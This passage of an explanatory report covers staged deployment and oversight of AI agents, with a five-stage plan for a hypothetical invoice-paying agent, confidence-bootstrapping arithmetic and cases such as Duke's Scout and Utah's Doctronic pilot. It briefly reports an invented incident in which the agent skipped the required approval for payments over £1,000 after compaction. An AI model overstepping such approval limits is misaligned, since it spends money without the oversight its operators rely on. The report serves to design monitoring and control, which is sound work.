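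Random samples are poor at catching rare errors. If one prescription in 1,000 is dangerous and the AI writes 1,000 a month, a 10% sample will include a dangerous one about once every ten months. Most of the dangerous prescriptions would be discovered only if a patient reported a problem.

### Reusable tasks in a hospital system

Duke University's health system gates the sharing of instructions that staff write for Scout, a system that searches a patient's record in several steps and answers questions with citations (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*). Users can save an instruction, such as one for drafting a discharge summary, but can share it only if it passes certain tests.

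| People using the task | Evidence needed to proceed | Highest failure rate still plausible after a perfect result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None beyond Scout's own approval, but the user checks every answer | |
| About 1 to 5 | Over 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance, in at least 5 patient cases | 45% |
| About 6 to 20 | At least 30 evaluated runs, which also cover safety | 10% |
| All eligible staff | Approval, followed by continuing automated checks | |

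With only five cases, "over 85%" means all five, since four out of five is 80%. A task that fails 30% of the time would pass this test about 17% of the time. The 45% upper bound on the failure rate comes from the exact formula, because the rule of three is too rough for five cases. Yeh and colleagues call the thresholds pragmatic and say that nobody has independently validated them.

Low thresholds are easier to defend for Scout than for an agent that pays bills, because Scout doesn't diagnose or recommend treatment and had already been through a randomised trial. Few tasks have also reached the last stage. By August 2026 staff had saved and used 752 tasks, but only two had completed approval for the whole health system.

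The choice of reviewer can matter as much as the number of runs. While testing a discharge-summary task, clinicians found that the model sometimes misread dose descriptions and added up the doses wrongly. The results looked plausible, so only people familiar with how doctors write such notes could spot the error. A reviewer without that knowledge would probably have checked thirty runs and passed them.

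Scout's records also show why a limit on users may not limit exposure. In one week in June 2026, tasks rose by 55% while active users rose by only 9%. A gate meant to limit exposure should therefore cap runs as well as users.

### Company reviews and canary releases

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own staff, and public release, with a review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI keeps models in closed test environments. When staff start using a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After release, the company also has to protect against misuse and misalignment at a much larger scale.

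A review can weigh other evidence besides a count of clean runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence about the risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls a safety case an aspiration, because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse. Two weaknesses of these reviews are that the company judges its own product and that its staff know far more about AI than most customers do.

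Software companies often release updates in small steps. In a canary release, a small share of users get the new version while everyone else keeps the old one. Engineers compare the two groups' error rates, and if the new version does worse, they return its users to the old one, which is called a rollback. Because both groups use the software at the same time, an outside problem, such as a bank outage, affects both and doesn't distort the comparison.

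A canary release works best when there is a lot of traffic and errors show up quickly. On a website that handles ten million requests a day, a 5% canary covers 500,000 of them. The chain's agent makes about 400 runs a day, so a 5% canary covers only 20, and after a day without failures, a failure rate as high as 14% would still be plausible. The chain would need to run its canary for weeks, and even then a duplicate payment might stay hidden until the supplier's statement arrived. Rolling back the software also wouldn't recover money the agent had already paid out.

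### Using each stage to justify the next

None of these schemes includes a rule for how much larger the next stage may be. Confidence bootstrapping, which Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini proposed for driverless cars, is one way to calculate this. As Salako and Muhammad describe it, the method starts with limited use and a pessimistic forecast for a limited amount of further use. Each period without a failure improves the forecast and can justify a longer period next.

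For a simple version of the calculation, suppose the managers are 90% confident that the agent has no fault that would make it pay a large bill without asking. If it has one, they don't know how often it would fail. The agent has completed 300 runs without such a failure, and the managers are considering another 900.

A pessimistic estimate uses the failure rate that makes a failure in the next 900 runs most likely, given that the first 300 had none. A faulty agent that failed very often would probably have failed already, and one that failed very rarely would probably get through the next 900 runs too. The worst case is in between, at about one failure in 630 runs. An agent with that failure rate has a 62% chance of passing the first 300 runs, so passing them lowers the probability that this agent is faulty from 10% to 6.4%. If it is faulty, it has a 76% chance of failing at least once in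 the next 900. The chance of a failure in the next stage is therefore 6.4% times 76%, or 4.9%.

In general, if θ is the starting confidence, *n* the number of clean runs, *m* the number of further runs and *q* the failure rate of a faulty agent, the chance of a failure in the next stage is

(1 − θ)(1 − *q*)ⁿ[1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*)ⁿ],

and the assessor uses the *q* that makes this largest. The answer depends almost entirely on how large the next stage is compared with all the clean runs so far.

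| Size of the next stage | Worst-case chance of a failure in it |
|---|---|
| As many runs as all the clean runs so far | 2.6% |
| 3 times as many | 4.9% |
| 9 times as many | 7.1% |
| 40 times as many (from 300 to 12,000) | 9.0% |

If the managers accept a risk of about 5% per stage, they can follow 300 clean runs with stages of 900, 3,600 and then 14,400 runs. Before the first run, the worst case is that the agent fails immediately, which has a probability of 10%. The first runs should therefore happen where a failure can't do damage.

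Staging may reveal a fault while few branches depend on the agent, but it doesn't make a faulty agent safer. The method also needs a starting confidence that the managers can defend, and it is a strong claim that a language model has no fault at all. If they are instead 90% confident that the agent fails at most once in a million runs, the worst case for the stage of 14,400 runs rises from 4.9% to 6.3%. All these figures assume that runs are independent and that the next stage resembles the earlier ones.

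### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A drug's molecule stays the same from the first trial to the pharmacy, but an agent's model, tools and instructions can all change within a month. A pilot's conditions can also change while it is running. During the Doctronic pilot, Utah removed one drug from the list of those the AI may renew and clarified the process for others. These changes may well be improvements, but the results from before and after them don't come from exactly the same system.

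Copies of an agent are also more alike than patients are. Patients differ in age, genes and the other medicines they take, so a drug rarely harms all of them on the same day. Copies of an agent can all fail together, as Waymo's cars did in the blackout, so a stage with many runs may test for a shared fault only once or twice.

In other ways, agents are much easier to test than drugs. Researchers can't give a volunteer 200 times the normal dose, but the chain can test its agent in June on the kind of mailbox it would get at year-end. It can also slow down a simulated bank, drop connections on purpose, start 200 agents in the same second, and repeat a failed run with one setting changed.

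Developers don't make enough use of this freedom. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) cites a study of open-source agents in which only about 7% to 8% of tests covered qualities such as security, speed and fault handling. Common tools for building agents rarely let testers cause a fault deliberately. Because runs vary by chance, one successful replay doesn't prove that a fix worked. Huo and colleagues add that there is no widely accepted standard for how much agent testing is enough.

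Agents can also go through a stage that has no real equivalent in drug testing. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "silent deployment", in which medical AI runs on real cases without affecting anyone's care. The hospital records what the AI would have recommended and how often doctors would have disagreed. This design hasn't been tested. Xu, Bao and colleagues also warn that passing this stage doesn't by itself justify live use, and that every move to a new stage needs criteria set in advance, named people in charge and a way to roll back.

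### Which changes should restart a stage?

Xu and colleagues argue that any change to a model, prompt, knowledge base or set of rules should create a new version, and that developers should work out what else depends on it before release. The amount of retesting should depend on what the change could affect, because repeating every stage after every small change would be so slow that developers might postpone useful fixes.

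*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring system for agents in drug development. The assessor scores the agent's autonomy from 1 to 10, then multiplies that score by factors for how hard the agent's actions are to reverse, how hard they are to trace, and how much they could affect patients. Other fields could replace the last factor with one for another kind of harm. Suppose the chain uses a factor of 1.25 for financial harm. An agent that only recommends payments scores 5 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 6.25, a moderate risk. If it can make payments that are hard to reverse, it scores 7 × 1.5 × 1 × 1.25 ≈ 13.1, a high risk.

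The factors are illustrative, so the exact scores mean little, but the example shows why a new permission can matter more than a new model. Burugupalli and colleagues would reassess an agent that gained the ability to change records or trigger actions. They also base the score on everything the agent could do if its controls failed. If the bookkeeper's login can change a supplier's bank details, that ability counts even if nobody intends the agent to use it.

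The chain could reasonably adopt these rules:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model | Every stage, though some can be shorter |
| A different model for writing summaries | Runs long enough to cause compaction |
| A reworded standing instruction | Tests for past faults, then a canary release |
| A new tool or a wider permission | Tests of the tool, then a period in which a person approves every use |
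| A new group of users | A supervised stage with those users |
| A change to the bank's payment system | Tests with heavy traffic and dropped connections |

In May 2026, Scout's developers found that part of the system could fail midway through a search and leave Scout to answer without any evidence. They fixed this and added two tests that run before every new deployment to check whether the fault has returned.

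The chain can follow such rules only if it knows about the changes, so its contract should require the vendor to announce them. After a change, the chain may be able to reuse some of its old evidence. Salako and Muhammad cite methods for doing so with driverless cars when an assessor can argue that the change was an improvement. That is hard to argue for a new language model, which can be better overall and worse in one respect. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4, for example, the rate of one kind of misbehaviour roughly tripled.

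### Who should decide when to proceed?

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell examined whether drug-style approval could work for the most advanced AI models. They saw several problems: the product is hard to define, its possible harms are deeply uncertain, risks can spread, and several companies may share responsibility for one system. The invoice agent is hard to define as a product, and several companies share responsibility for it. A regulator could approve the language model without learning anything about the vendor's compaction program or the chain's payment tool.

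The case for outside approval is that companies have strong reasons to proceed and patients often can't judge the risk. Sunil reports that Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and other experts accept that AI might prescribe medicines but want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter objecting to the Doctronic pilot. State officials replied that they had vetted the safety plan and consulted medical specialists, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected that under such plans "human review becomes episodic rather than continuous".

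The Utah Department of Commerce argues that a controlled 12-month release lets the state collect evidence before it permanently changes the law. Delay would also harm some patients who have no good alternative, since up to 500,000 people in Utah lack adequate access to mental health care. The state has not waived companies' liability if patients are harmed. The state's early results from Doctronic are encouraging because the AI was generally too cautious, and most of its disagreements with doctors involved mild risks. But these results come from the state's own summary of a pilot it approved, and an independent evaluation had only just begun.

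The chance to learn is a good argument for releasing an agent early when the organisation can detect and undo failures, but a much weaker one when nobody can reverse the agent's actions or nobody is checking the results. A sensible compromise is to let companies start quickly with limited permissions and require outside approval before they widen them. Utah does roughly this by requiring written approval between Nolla's stages. But such approvals need capable staff, and Utah has about 40 more pilot proposals to evaluate. The state is still comparing several long-term models, including clinical trials, licences like those for doctors, supervision by doctors, and oversight for as long as the AI is in use.

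### A staged plan for the invoice agent

The chain could put its agent through five stages. Each branch makes about 60 runs a month, with six payments per run. A payment is "large" if it is over £1,000, and "wrong" if it is a duplicate or has the wrong amount or supplier.

| | 1. Simulated office | 2. Silent run | 3. Full approval | 4. Partial approval | 5. Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branches | None | 200 | 40 | 100 | 180 |
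| Runs | 3,000 ordinary and 20 very large | 1,200 ordinary and 10 very large | 2,400 | 6,000 | 10,800 a month |
| Largest input | 9,000 messages | 9,000 old messages | 400 messages | 400 messages | 9,000 messages, in checked batches |
| Longest run | Several hours | Several hours | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes per batch |
| Agents at once | 200, with bank faults | 200, on the last day of the month | Up to 40 | Up to 100 | Up to 180 |
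| Supervision | A program checks every payment | A program compares the agent's payments with the bookkeepers' | Bookkeepers approve every payment | Bookkeepers approve large payments, and auditors check 10% of the rest | As in stage 4, but auditors check 5% |
| Stop if | The agent tries to make a large payment without asking | As in stage 1 | The agent makes any payment without approval | The agent makes a large payment without approval, or a seventh wrong payment | As in stage 4, but at the tenth wrong payment in a month |
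| Rollback | Not needed | Switch the agent off | Pay by hand | Cancel waiting payments and return to stage 3 | As in stage 4, or restore the previous version |

In the first stage, the managers test the agent under conditions that an ordinary pilot would miss. They use full-size mailboxes with a large bill near the end, a year of notes containing some errors, and ten tests in which 200 agents start together. In the earlier invented incident report, the agent broke the £1,000 rule in 15 of 40 runs after compaction. Twenty very large runs would almost certainly reveal a fault that common.

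Stage 2 adds ten runs on real branches' old mail. Even if all 30 very large runs went perfectly, a failure rate of nearly 10% would remain plausible, which could mean failures in about 19 of the 200 branches at year's end. The payment tool therefore enforces the £1,000 limit itself from stage 3 on.

In the silent run, the payment tool records each payment and returns a fake confirmation but sends no money. Because this stage can't harm a branch, it can include all 200 from the start, with six ordinary runs each. If the correlation between runs in the same branch is 0.3, these 1,200 runs give about as much information as 480 independent ones, and if none fail, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6%. The same number of runs in 20 branches would be equivalent to only 64 independent runs, and the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 4.7%. The silent run doesn't test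 what happens when the real bank drops a connection, which is one reason for stage 3.

In stage 3 the bookkeepers approve each payment, and the managers count every refusal or correction as a failure by the agent. They also plant some wrong payments, which the bank will block. Burugupalli and colleagues point out that human review works only if reviewers have the information, authority and time to prevent harm, so the approval screen should show the original invoice beside the payment.

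Stage 4 has 2.5 times as many runs as stage 3, which is within the threefold limit from confidence bootstrapping. If neither stage has a serious failure, the full release can run for two months under the same limit before the managers need to reassess. Small payments wait until the next morning, and a program looks for duplicates overnight, so the chain can cancel many mistakes before any money leaves.

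The managers decide to tolerate one wrong payment in 2,000 runs. An agent that just meets this standard would make an average of three wrong payments in stage 4, with only a 3% chance of reaching the limit of seven. An agent four times worse would have a 95% chance of reaching it, typically after about 3,500 runs. The managers can count continuously without raising the risk of a false alarm, because the limit applies to the total for the whole stage.

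Some of these choices have much better support than others.

| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Test full-size mailboxes before the release | Evidence that rules can disappear during compaction |
| Enforce the £1,000 limit in the payment tool | Evidence that reminders to the model don't always work |
| Start 200 agents at once in a simulation | Evidence from failures of large fleets |
| Use all 200 branches in the silent run | Arithmetic, with an assumed correlation |
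| Allow at most three times as many runs in the next stage | Arithmetic, but the 90% starting confidence and 5% risk are judgement |
| Tolerate one wrong payment in 2,000 runs | Judgement about costs |
| Audit 10% of payments, then 5% | Judgement |

The audits can't confirm that the agent meets the standard for wrong payments, which is one in 12,000. If the auditors check 3,600 of the payments in stage 4 and find nothing wrong, an error rate as high as one in 1,200 is still plausible. Audits are still useful for finding kinds of error that the overnight program doesn't look for.

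### What the plan would cost

The managers could estimate the cost of running the model from Scout's mid-2026 price of about $1.14 per million tokens. An ordinary run of 50 steps, averaging 12,000 tokens in the window, would cost about 70 cents. A very large run might take 10,000 steps, averaging 90,000 tokens, and cost about $1,000.

| Stage | Calendar time | Staff time | Model use |
|---|---|---|---|
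| 1. Simulated office | 6 weeks | 480 hours, for two engineers | $22,000 |
| 2. Silent run | 1 month | 18 hours, to examine 216 differences | $11,000 |
| 3. Full approval | 2 months | 120 hours, at 30 seconds per payment | $1,600 |
| 4. Partial approval | 2 months | 120 hours, at 2 minutes per audited payment | $4,100 |
| Total before release | 6.5 months | 738 hours | About $39,000 |

The engineers' time and the number of differences are guesses. The staff time leaves out approvals of large payments in stage 4. Stages 3 and 4 each include a month of waiting for suppliers' statements. After the release, the audits would take about 108 hours a month.

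If the agent saves each of the 200 bookkeepers an hour a week, it saves about 870 hours a month, which is more than all the staff time spent before the release. The 6.5-month delay would lose much more time, about 5,600 hours minus whatever the agent saves during stages 3 and 4.

The managers should therefore look for ways to save time before they cut the number of runs. The silent run can't send any money, so it could take place while the engineers are still testing the simulated office. That would save a month, which is worth more than all the staff time in the plan. The managers could also ask suppliers for weekly statements, so they wouldn't have to wait a full month to find out whether a stage was clean.
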